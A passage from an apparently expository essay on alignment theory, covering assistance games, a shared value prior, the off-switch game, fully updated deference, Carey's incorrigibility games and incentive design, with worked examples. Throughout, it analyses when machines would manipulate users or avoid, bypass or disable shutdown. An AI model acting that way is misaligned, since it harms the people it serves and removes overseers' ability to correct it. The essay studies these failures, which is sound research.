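Now suppose that the prior is true with ε = 1/18 and that the two people disagree, with team M's human having a preference θ just above 1/2. If the other human is forced to state "type one", each assistant makes 90 of type one, which is worth 180θ to team M's human. This is less than 100 because θ is below 5/9. If both assistants hold the prior and nobody interferes, each makes 50 of each type and she gets exactly 100, so manipulating the other human would make her worse off.

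The result changes if only team M's assistant holds the prior. Team T's assistant then takes its user at her word and makes 90 of type two. With team M's mixed batch, the total is 50 of type one and 140 of type two, worth 140 − 90θ to team M's human. Manipulation yields more than this when θ is above 14/27 (about 0.519), which is true in two-thirds of the range between 1/2 and 5/9.

Team M's assistant doesn't know θ, so it can't apply that threshold directly and has to use an average. If every pair of preferences within 1/18 of each other is equally likely, the average θ of a person who says "type one" when the other says "type two" is 1/2 + 1/54 = 14/27, so manipulating and observing tie. The table gives team M's expected reward when the two people disagree. As before, V0, Vobs and Vdo are the values of doing neither, observing and manipulating. The top row assumes that the two preferences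 are unrelated and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Assistants that hold the prior | V0 (neither) | Vobs (observe) | Vdo (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 135 |
| Only team M's | 90 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Both | 96.7 | 100 | 93.3 |

The prior raises the value of observing, as Ward and colleagues intended, but only from 0 to 3.3. It lowers the value of changing much more, because someone who is nearly indifferent between the vaccines has little to gain from getting more of one type. The value of changing falls from 45 to 3.3 if team M's assistant alone holds the prior, and to −3.3 if both assistants do. In that case, team M's assistant would leave the target alone even if it could not see what she said.

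The prior also makes disagreement rarer, reducing it from half the time with unrelated preferences to once in 35 cases. When the two people agree, forcing the statement changes nothing. Averaged over all cases, changing beats observing by 22.5 without the prior, and observing beats changing by about 0.2 when both assistants hold it. In this game, the prior works mainly by leaving the assistant very little to gain from manipulation. A modest side benefit from making the threat would outweigh the 0.2 margin, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that influencing the target may be worth more than observing her even with the prior.

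If only team M's assistant holds the prior, manipulation becomes worthwhile on average once ε exceeds 1/18, the same figure as in the paper. If both teams' assistants hold it, observing remains better on average until ε reaches 1/6. A designer can therefore allow people to differ by three times as much if the other team's designer makes the same assumption.

### What manipulation does to the evidence

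The case for leaving the target alone depends on manipulation destroying the evidence in her answer. Ward and colleagues support this with a theorem in the informal summary. A manipulator can make a target T follow any policy it likes, and an observer sees only the resulting policy, m(T). The manipulator is also indifferent about which targets end up with which policies, which Ward and colleagues take to mean that m(T) stays the same when T changes. Changing the target's reward function is one way of changing T, so it doesn't affect m(T). The observed policy therefore carries no information about the target's reward function.

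The argument depends almost entirely on the formal condition, which indifference alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose a restaurant manager needs fifty of a hundred guests to order lentils and is indifferent about which fifty. If sixty guests prefer lentils, the manager could talk ten of them into ordering fish and leave everyone else alone, so that anyone who orders lentils still prefers them.

Pfeffer and Gal's restriction on strategies can close this gap. Under it, an agent does not vary its behaviour with information that makes no difference to it, so an indifferent restaurant would assign dishes without regard to taste. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example in which one player sees a card that is high, middling or low and tells a second player, truthfully or not, which it is. The second player wins money by guessing the card correctly. The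 first earns $10 if the guess is high, $5 if it is middling and $1 if it is low, whatever the card is. He has no reason to say different things about different cards, so the second player ignores him.

Total loss of information is the extreme case, and Ward notes that the loss will be less severe if the manipulator has imperfect control. In the kitchen example, if steering towards lentils works half the time and otherwise has no effect, 57 of the 60 lentil-lovers and 22 of the 40 fish-lovers pick lentils. Someone who picks lentils then has a 72 per cent chance of preferring them, compared with 93 per cent without steering and 60 per cent when steering always works. A pick of fish is as informative as it would be without steering, because only users whom the steering failed to move pick fish.

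According to Ward, the manipulation need not take place, so long as the observer does not know whether it has. Here, though, suspicion only reduces what the observer can learn. By the same arithmetic, an observer who thinks it equally likely that a user was steered or left alone should also put the chance at 72 per cent. Suspicion still harms others besides the manipulator, since team T's own assistant has to discount its user's words if it suspects that someone has threatened her.

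Ward's corollary covers manipulators that are not indifferent. If some targets are easier to push towards a given policy than others, an observer who knows how the manipulator assigns policies can infer the preference from the behaviour. For example, a manipulator that reversed every answer would hide nothing from someone who knew it did so. *When Your AIs Deceive You* examines a similar problem: how much a system can learn from the feedback of people who saw only part of what happened, if it knows and allows for what they could not see. In both cases, the learner loses less information when it understands the distortion.

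### If people want different things

Rohin Shah also thought the benefit would be temporary, and he was wary of building in an assumption that might be false. Ward replied that he was not sure he endorsed the prior himself, but he thought it was the right type of solution, namely an assumption about the training environment that would encourage cooperation. He had found it hard to think of a more robust one.

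The paper defends the assumption as realistic in open-ended, general domains, citing support from psychology and AI alignment research. Its psychology source is Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind* (2012), subtitled *Why Good People Are Divided by Politics and Religion*. The vaccine game requires two people to differ by less than an eighteenth of the whole scale on the question that divides the teams, which is the ratio of two vaccines. People may well agree about a great deal, such as wanting to be healthy and wanting their children to be safe, but that would not show that they agree this closely about the ratio.

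Ward and colleagues also argue that designers would adopt the prior out of self-interest, since an assistant that can learn from everyone earns more reward. According to the informal summary, this holds if the prior is correct. The prior is wrong for the two people in the vaccine game with θ = 1 and θ = 0. If both assistants hold it anyway and nobody manipulates anyone, each assistant sees the disagreement, concludes that its user is nearly indifferent, and makes 50 of each type. Both users then get 100, more than the 90 they would have got from assistants that understood their preferences.

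Either designer can do better by dropping the assumption. If only one does, that designer's assistant makes 90 of its user's type while the other still makes the mixed batch, so its own user gets 140 and the other user gets 50. If both designers drop it, both users are back at 90. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. The prior helps an assistant serve its user when people are similar, but when they are not, it makes the assistant cooperate by mistake, at its user's expense if the other side doesn't make the same mistake. Ward and colleagues list coordination failures caused by misperception among the prior's drawbacks, and self-interested designers have no reason to keep a prior that has this effect.

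Even if the prior is right that people have similar preferences, they may still compete for what they value. In the reconstruction, a vaccine counts for both people whichever team makes it, so similar preferences align their interests. But if each person wanted vaccines for her own country and the ingredients for type one were scarce, two people with the same θ favoring type one would compete for those ingredients. Team M's assistant could learn about its user by watching the other human, but it would also gain by persuading the other human to want type two. The prior would then raise the value of both observing the other human's action and changing it, and the assumption of similar preferences doesn't determine which would rise more.

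*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) extends assistance games to cases where the person and the assistant each see only part of the world, and shows that even an assistant whose goals match the person's perfectly must sometimes obstruct information. The shared value prior can remove conflict of interest as a reason for interfering, but other reasons can remain.

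### Learning from some people and manipulating the rest

The vaccine game has only one stranger. A commenter on the Ward and colleagues summary asked what would happen with many. An assistant may need to watch some number of unmanipulated people to be sure enough of what its user wants, but once it has watched enough of them, it has a reason to poison everyone else. Ward agreed and said he had not considered this possibility.

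In the two-state example, suppose everyone has the same taste θ, each person's pick independently matches θ nine times in ten, and the assistant starts out considering both values of θ equally likely. The assistant still has a single decision worth 10 to get right, and it earns the bonus b for every person who picks 1. It has to decide in advance whom to leave alone.

As before, watching one person is worth 4 and steering her is worth b/2 on average, so the assistant leaves her alone if b is below 8. Watching a second person adds nothing, because when the two differ the assistant can do no better than follow the first. Watching a third makes a majority possible and raises the chance of a correct decision from 90 to 97.2 per cent. The second and third people together are worth 0.72 as evidence, and steering both is worth b on average, so the assistant leaves them alone only if b is below 0.72.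 For the fourth and fifth, the limit is about 0.19.

With ten people and a bonus of 4, the assistant can expect about 30 if it leaves everyone alone and 45 if it steers everyone. Its best plan is to leave one person alone and steer the other nine, for an expected 47. The shared value prior protects that one person by making her choice informative about the others, but it also makes observing the others redundant. The assistant would presumably steer whoever is easiest to move. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) describes training for positive user feedback as an incentive to target vulnerable users in this way.

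The result depends on the stakes staying fixed. If each additional person brought another decision that needed separate evidence, because tastes differed in detail, the assistant would have more reason to observe each of them. A looser prior has this effect, since observing one person doesn't make it redundant to observe another who is only roughly similar. But each stranger then also reveals less about the assistant's own user, so observing any one of them is worth less to begin with.

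Learning from everyone also gives people a reason to misreport. In the vaccine game with the prior, suppose the two people have θ = 0.43 and θ = 0.46. Both prefer type two, and if both say so, the assistants make 180 of it, worth 102.6 to the first person and 97.2 to the second. If the second person says "type one" instead, the assistants make mixed batches because the reports disagree, and these are worth 100 to each person. She gains 2.8 by lying and the other person loses 2.6, even though neither assistant manipulates anyone. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study how people misreport to steer a system that learns from many of them. They find that a single strategic participant can pull existing methods arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that removes the incentive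 to lie performs k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of participants.

In his reply about many people, Ward added that when several agents could manipulate the same target, not manipulating her is a social dilemma, because if any one of them does so, the others can learn nothing from her. Suppose each of n other agents leaves her alone with a probability of 90 per cent, and any that interferes is equally likely to push her towards 1 or 2. In the two-state example with b = 4, observing her is then worth 4 × 0.9ⁿ. Changing her action is still worth 2, provided that the assistant pushes last. With six other agents, observing is worth 2.1, so the assistant still does better to leave her alone. With seven, observing is worth 1.9, and the assistant does better to manipulate her.

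## The case that uncertainty makes a machine defer, and whether it lasts

The shared value prior gives a machine a reason to leave strangers alone. An older argument of the same form concerns the machine's own user and her decision whether to switch it off. The machine can change that decision by disabling the switch, or observe it by waiting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine unsure what its user wants will prefer to wait, because her decision is evidence about what she wants. Researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. If the argument works, uncertainty makes a machine corrigible without any special code for obeying.

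### One person, one machine and a switch

In the game, a robot has a plan that is worth U to a person, on a scale where switching the robot off is worth 0. The person knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but it aims to do what is best for her. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once without consulting her, announce the plan and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

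Acting at once fixes her action at "do not switch off" and has an expected utility of E[U]. Switching itself off is worth 0. The best the robot can do without consulting her is therefore max(E[U], 0), which plays the part of Vdo in the earlier formulas. Waiting plays the part of Vobs. A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

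E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the meal planner is deciding whether to order a year's supply of lentils, and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the order is worth 10 to the user and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Ordering without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the planner asks, the user approves the order only when it is good for her, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 4 more than ordering without asking.

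The gain from waiting is never negative, for the same reason that free information never lowers expected utility, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. It is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. Even a robot that is almost certain of its plan loses nothing by waiting, since a rational person stops only the plans that are bad for her. But this holds only if her decision depends on U. If a coin toss decided whether the plan went ahead, the expected utility of waiting would be half of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

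The size of the gain depends on how unsure the robot is. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then U = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative probability Φ. U is positive when Z is above −μ/σ, so

E[max(U, 0)] = ∫ (μ + σz) φ(z) dz, from z = −μ/σ upwards.

The part with μ gives μ times the probability that U is positive, which is Φ(μ/σ). For the other part, the integral of zφ(z) from any point c upwards is φ(c). Together,

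E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

If μ = 1, acting at once is worth 1. With σ = 2, waiting is worth about 1.40, a gain of 0.40. With σ = 0.5, waiting is worth 1.004, a gain of 0.004. Reducing the robot's σ to a quarter of its value therefore shrinks the gain by a factor of almost 100.

### A person who makes mistakes

Waiting is riskier than ordinary observing. An agent that only observes can ignore what it sees, and the proof that free information does no harm relies on that freedom. A robot can't overrule a person who has switched it off, so waiting can be worse than acting if she might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Only the car knows what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

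For simplicity, suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, regardless of the value of U. Each mistake loses |U|, so mistakes reduce the average value of waiting by e × E|U|, and the robot should wait only if e is less than the gain divided by E|U|. In the table, μ stays at 1.

| σ | Gain from waiting if she makes no mistakes | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 22% |
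| 1 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

A very unsure robot will defer to a person who is wrong one time in five, but a fairly confident one will bypass a person who is wrong only one time in a hundred.

A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people take more care when more is at stake. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the person allows the plan with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), so most of her mistakes happen when U is near zero. A larger β makes her less reliable. If the robot's belief is normal, the gain from waiting is

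σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is the benefit of her decisions responding to U, and it shrinks towards zero as σ does. The second term doesn't. With β = 1, a robot that has become sure that U is 1 still expects her to switch it off 27 per cent of the time, and loses 0.27 by waiting.

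Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar result for a robot that learns from the preferences a person reports. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, the robot does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utilities. A system that outputs a single best estimate of what she wants, as an ordinary neural network does, fails this condition by design. Benavoli and colleagues also criticise *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) for modelling an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. A robot should do the opposite of what such a person decides, so we can learn little from this model about people who are usually right.

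### What is left once the machine has learned

Every decision the machine observes reduces the uncertainty that made observing worthwhile. For this reason, Rohin Shah expected the shared value prior to deter manipulation only for a while, even if some uncertainty never went away. The prior would also shorten that period, because it would let the machine learn faster by learning from everyone it meets.

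The two-state example shows the decline. With q = 0.9 and b = 4, as before, the value of observing is 10(q − p) when p is below q, and the value of changing is b(p + q − 2pq).

| Confidence p that θ = 1 | Value of observing | Value of changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.36 |
| 0.794 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

Manipulation becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.79. Observing has no value once p reaches 0.9, even though the assistant then still has a one in ten chance of being wrong. A single contrary action would only bring it back to even odds, which is not enough to change its decision. The value of changing the user's action also falls, but not to zero, because even a user who certainly prefers lentils picks fish one time in ten, and the assistant loses its commission when she does.

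The decline can be quick. An assistant that starts evenly divided and sees the user pick lentils once moves to p = 0.9. If she picks fish instead, it becomes 90 per cent sure that she prefers fish. Watching a second pick is then worth nothing, and steering her towards lentils is worth 3.28, because she would otherwise pick them only 18 per cent of the time. By leaving her alone on the first evening, the assistant learns enough to make steering her attractive on the second. With more grocery orders at stake, watching a few more picks would be worthwhile, but each adds less than the ones before.

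Growing confidence left the threshold unchanged as long as it fell short of certainty. Perfect evidence (q = 1) was the exception, because a single pick then makes the assistant certain. If the user picks lentils, the assistant gains nothing by steering her later, since she will always pick them anyway. If she picks fish, it gains the full bonus by steering her every time.

Shah's objection applies less well to the vaccine game. In the reconstruction above, the prior protected the target mainly by leaving the assistant little to gain. Suppose the prior is true with ε = 1/18, both assistants hold it, and team M's assistant has learned its user's θ exactly. If the two people disagree, the user's θ is below 5/9. Leaving the other person alone then gives her 100, while forcing the other person's statement gives her 50 + 90θ, which is less than 100. If the two people agree, there is nothing to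 force. Learning θ therefore removes the part of the deterrent that comes from observing, but not the part that comes from having little to gain, provided that people really are that similar.

### Fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already made a stronger version of the objection. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a machine that assigns equal probability to three utility functions and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers rush for the off switch, the machine rules out the first function and assigns each of the other two a probability of one half.

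Suppose any compromise between the two remaining functions would score 50 out of 100 on the true one. People on their own would pursue the true one less efficiently than a machine could, but would still score 70. Of these options, the machine does best by letting people shut it down. The argument works only if the compromise is poor. If one function counts paperclips and the other counts staples, a universe filled with half of each would probably score higher on either function than anything people would do.

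But the machine can also avoid the shutdown, find out from people which function is the true one, and then pursue it itself, for a score near 100. The designer cannot easily remove this option. Shutdown looked attractive only because people knew the answer and would act on it, and if they do, the machine can learn the answer by watching them. If nothing it could observe would settle the question, the machine has no reason to consult anyone. It weights the two functions by their probabilities and behaves as if it had a single fixed goal.

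This goes further than Shah's comment in one respect. He expected the machine to start manipulating after it had learned, but a machine that can foresee how much it will learn has a reason to protect itself from shutdown while it is still uncertain.

In the off-switch game, the robot can't disable the switch, learn about U some other way, and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of this option as a third condition on their result, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, a robot that could learn the sign of U by other means, without giving up any utility, would expect 1.40, the same as from waiting. Waiting would be worth more only if it had some other advantage, and it would be worth less if the person sometimes pressed the switch by mistake.

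Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the argument with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell the machine it should let them shut it down because only they know the colour. It asks them what the colour is, and once they answer "red", it has no further use for them. The goal is deliberately outrageous, but Alexander says the same reasoning applies to a machine whose idea of human preferences is only 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent wrong.

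He also published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell replied that "keep observing" is itself a plan, and that the machine should announce it and let people object unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He added that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero at the start. He argued that if its final goal were 0.1 per cent off, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what was possible, far more than they would achieve on their own. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected any learning rule anyone can currently write down to settle far from human values.

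Alexander didn't take a side, but he thought the dispute depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. The way a machine decides whether to defer supports his view. It waits for a person's decision if it thinks she is reliable enough, and it judges her reliability by its own model of what is good for her. If that model is wrong, the machine counts her justified objections as errors, and each one gives it less reason to wait for her next decision.

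### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what such a machine would do. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's games, a person recommends an action at each step, and the machine decides whether to follow the recommendation. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In nine cases out of ten, the machine has the right formula for how her reward depends on θ. In the tenth, a programmer has written a plus instead of a minus, and the machine does not allow for this possibility. Carey asks whether the person has any strategy that gives her a positive expected reward.

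In the first game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The faulty machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 for either value of θ. It is as uncertain about θ as the sound machine, and it gets just as much information from her recommendation. But nothing it could learn about θ would change its decision, so the value of observing her is zero. In 5 per cent of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. This lowers her expected reward by 2.5, which is more than she can make up in the other cases.

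The next game adds a shutdown command, and the faulty machine ignores it for the same reason. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey this one command, she can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine does something else. She then gets 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But in a further game, the machine can take a route where the command isn't available. The faulty machine takes it because people occasionally give the command by mistake.

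Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward is large, every machine shuts down, including the ones that work properly, and the person gets nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the machine would have gained by continuing, the faulty machine accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would leave it worse off, but avoids the button when doing so brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts.

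All of these games use a sign error, but Carey says that a mistaken prior would cause the same trouble. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game is sure that its plan is worth either 1 or 3 to the person, with equal probability, when the plan is actually worth −50. The robot is uncertain about the plan's value, but it gives no probability to the plan being harmful. If it thinks she is perfectly rational, it expects to gain nothing by waiting for her decision. If it thinks she makes mistakes 1 per cent of the time, it expects to lose 0.02 by waiting, so it goes ahead. Arbital's *Corrigibility* describes a machine that has concluded that people are happiest on either a certain opiate or a certain stimulant. When they resist the opiate, it takes their resistance as evidence for the stimulant and gives them that instead.

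Giving the machine a wider range of possibilities helps to some extent. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), found that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something its owner cares about. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient, and still serves its owner better than one that obeys blindly. They therefore recommend erring towards the richer model. But if something is missing, more data won't necessarily reveal it. In Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a robot with an incomplete model of a person's preferences keeps making wrong choices indefinitely.

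Milli and colleagues also suggested a check, in which the robot simply obeys for a trial period and then acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the person's orders well. Carey describes a robot that passes this check and is still dangerous, because its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial the person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. Afterwards it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, it will never obey a shutdown order again.

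In milder cases, the machine has considered the truth but thinks it unlikely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The person can put the next block on top or at the side. Only the side makes sense if she wants the first shape, but either place makes sense if she wants the second. A robot that reads her move as ordinary building work therefore treats a block at the side as two-to-one evidence for the first shape. Suppose she wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of 0.3. Putting the block at the side raises that probability only to 0.46, so the robot builds the second shape, and she cannot stop it. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wrong shape is above two-thirds.

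Their solution is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the first. In the two-state example, this is like raising q. Observing has some value until p reaches q, so a robot that treats people's moves as clearer signals remains open to correction at higher levels of confidence. This doesn't help Carey's faulty machines, which understand the signal but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

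### Whether anything renews the deterrent

One reply to the objection is that a machine that has learned what people want needs less correction. This is right in the off-switch game. As the robot becomes sure of U, its gain from waiting falls to zero because a rational person would no longer overrule it, and it also gains nothing by bypassing her. This replaces the lost deterrent, but only if the machine has learned the truth and has no aims of its own. At p = 1, the assistant with the commission knows exactly what its user likes and still gains 0.40 by steering her. A machine's knowledge of its own user also doesn't protect anyone else. Yudkowsky accepted that a machine with a perfect rule for learning human values would be safe to leave in charge, but pointed out that it would still not let anyone switch it off.

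A designer could instead try to keep the machine uncertain. In his answer to Shah, Ward suggested looking for approaches that do this indefinitely, or at least for longer. One simple way is to make the machine doubt its evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were less sure than their evidence warranted. These robots had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the people they served, and the loss was steeper when they had more actions to choose from.

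Ward's first suggestion was that the person might be uncertain too. If so, her choices are weaker evidence, so observing them is worth less from the start. With q at 0.7 instead of 0.9 and the assistant evenly divided, the bonus needed to make steering worthwhile falls from 8 to 4. The assistant does need to see her pick lentils three times in a row, instead of once, to be 90 per cent confident of her taste. But one pick already takes it to p = 0.7, where the next pick by itself can't change the order.

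Deference is likely to last longer if the person is still finding out what she likes. Someone who has never eaten lentils learns her taste by trying them, so her later choices are better evidence than her first ones, and the assistant has a reason to wait for them. Hadfield-Menell studies a robot that helps a person who doesn't yet know which of several options is best. In this case, the deterrent lasts until she has made up her mind.

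A person may never rank some options because they are not comparable for her. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone choosing between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions, and so look irrational to a robot that assumes she can rank everything. This uncertainty lasts, but it doesn't make observing her more valuable, because her next choice can't reveal a ranking that doesn't exist. A machine that assumes there is one averages over the possible rankings. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of assistance games, that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. Lasting uncertainty can deter the machine only if it expects the person's future choices to reduce that uncertainty.

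Ward's other suggestion, that preferences change over time or with context, meets this condition. Suppose the user's taste has a 2 per cent chance each day of switching between lentils and fish. Every evening the assistant places an order worth 10 that depends on her current taste, and it considers only that order. It starts by thinking either taste equally likely, lets her choose, and sees her pick lentils, which makes it 90 per cent confident that she prefers them. While it steers her after that, it learns nothing new about her taste, so after n evenings its confidence has fallen to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.96ⁿ. It therefore steers her for seven evenings and lets her choose on the eighth, when its confidence drops below 0.794 and observing her choice is again worth more than changing it.

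If her first pick was fish, the assistant steers her for longer, waiting 23 evenings before it lets her choose again. It gains more from steering her in this case because she would seldom pick lentils unprompted. An assistant that planned ahead would let her choose somewhat more often, since each unsteered choice would also help with later orders. If her taste changed at random every day, it would never steer her. Changing preferences therefore make observing valuable again, but unless they change quickly, the machine can check them occasionally and manipulate people in between. It might also find ways to influence how their preferences change.

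How the off-switch game goes when the same person and machine play it repeatedly is still an open question, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves for future work. There is less doubt that machines that are uncertain about human preferences can be built at scale than there was when Yudkowsky and Russell argued about it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that plays an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Other researchers no longer rely on this uncertainty, as in *The Oversight Game* itself and Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which gives the machine a fixed ranking of utilities with its ordinary task at the bottom.

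## The case for removing the incentive by design

The deterrents described so far work only while one quantity exceeds another, and a designer controls few of these quantities. The assistant grows more confident as it learns, a supplier can raise the commission, and manipulation takes less effort as the assistant gets better at it. If the value of observing only outweighs the incentive to manipulate, rather than removing it, the assistant could therefore start manipulating later, perhaps long after anyone last tested the system.

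The alternative is to build the machine so that it gains nothing by influencing the person. Everitt and colleagues' theorem guarantees this, whatever the numbers are, if the designer removes every path of arrows from the machine's decision through the person's action to its utility. The designer still has to draw the arrows correctly, but many of them follow from choices the designer makes anyway, such as what to include in the objective. If the objective doesn't depend on a variable at all, becoming more confident and skilled gives the machine no reason to control that variable.

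### What a diagram can settle

To test whether a variable can have value of information, Everitt and colleagues add an arrow from it to the decision. They then check whether the variable could still be evidence about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent sees. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's high school passes the test because it affects her education and therefore her grades, but her gender fails because it affects nothing else in the diagram.

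The test for value of control first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that can't help the agent. A variable passes if a path of arrows still leads from it to a utility. Shachter and Heckerman use "control" to mean choosing how a variable depends on its causes, and a variable can pass even if the agent doesn't have that power. For a system that recommends posts, the opinions users held before they saw any posts pass the test, although the system can't change them. Everitt and colleagues therefore added the instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the agent's decision through the variable to a utility.

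In a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both value of information and an instrumental control incentive, because an agent cannot see the effects of a decision before making it. A diagram in which observing competes with changing therefore needs two decisions. In the kitchen diagram, these are the menu and the grocery order. To match the two-state example, the user's pick becomes a circle and two diamonds replace the single one. The first is the commission, with an arrow from the pick. The second is how well the groceries suit the user, with arrows from her taste and the grocery order. The other arrows stay the same.

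We can test each decision by holding the assistant's rule for the other fixed. The pick has value of information for the order, because her taste influences both the pick and how well the groceries suit her. It has an instrumental control incentive for the menu, because a path runs from the menu through the pick to the commission. A second path runs from the menu through the pick and the order to the groceries.

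This diagram is the same whether the bonus is 4, when observing is better, or 10, when changing is better. The definition behind the test uses numbers but doesn't settle the comparison either. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its expected utility would change when the variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, with everything else unchanged. An honest pick and a steered one differ in value at either bonus, so the assistant has the incentive even when its best policy is to keep the menu honest. Removing every path through the pick removes the assistant's reason to override her choice, but also its reason to keep her choice informative.

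### Scoring the agent on original opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to the recommender. Its designers want clicks, but they don't want it to make users' clicks more predictable by polarising them. The posts affect users' opinions, and those opinions affect clicks, so a recommender rewarded for clicks has an incentive to control opinions. In the redesign, it is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of each user's original opinions. This removes the path from posts to reward through changed opinions. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still looks for posts that the user would like.

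Suppose a recommender shows a user ten posts, and she clicks on an ordinary post half the time. She clicks on a polarising post 30 per cent of the time at first, but 80 per cent of the time once she has seen one. Ten ordinary posts get 5 clicks on average, and ten polarising posts get 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. A recommender that maximises actual clicks therefore shows the polarising posts. The redesigned recommender scores posts using a model of her original opinions, which gives the polarising series only 3 clicks, so it shows ordinary posts and its owner gives up an average of 2.5 clicks per user.

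The same change works in the two-state example if the supplier bases the commission on what a model predicts the user would have picked from an ordinary menu, instead of on what she actually picks. With b = 4, the assistant expects a commission of 2 whatever it does to the menu. Vdo falls from 9 to 7, the same as V0, so the assistant gains nothing by changing her pick. Vobs stays at 11. Raising the commission no longer favors manipulation, since it adds the same amount to every option.

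Observing the user's pick is still valuable here because it reveals her real taste, which the groceries have to suit. The recommender's whole score comes from the model, so a recommender that can consult the model gains nothing by watching how the user reacts. In that case, the redesign has removed the value of observing her along with the value of changing her.

A good model of original opinions is also hard to get. It has to predict what the user would have clicked before the recommender influenced her, but most of the data comes from people it has already influenced. Suppose a post about a diet makes readers keener on the diet and teaches them terms that make later posts about it easier to follow. The designer wants to exclude the change of opinion but keep the knowledge. Since every reader who sees the post changes in both ways, the data contain nobody who learned the terms and kept her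 original opinion. A model that attributes the extra clicks to knowledge will therefore fit as well as one that attributes them to opinion, and a recommender that uses the first model will go on influencing opinions much as before.

One reply is to exclude both effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one on offer, so that no earlier post has changed the reader. If users typically see ten posts in a session, training only on the first discards nine-tenths of the data. The recommender also gets no reward for teaching readers something useful.

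Even an accurate model doesn't guarantee that users' opinions stay the same. As Everitt and colleagues note, instrumental control incentives don't cover side effects. If every available post is polarising, the recommender will polarise its users even though it has no incentive to do so.

### Goals that the agent cannot rig

The recommender's designer knows what to count and removes one way the system could increase it. But a machine that learns its goal from people might influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies machines that learn a reward function while already acting on it, and defines two properties that a learning process should have.

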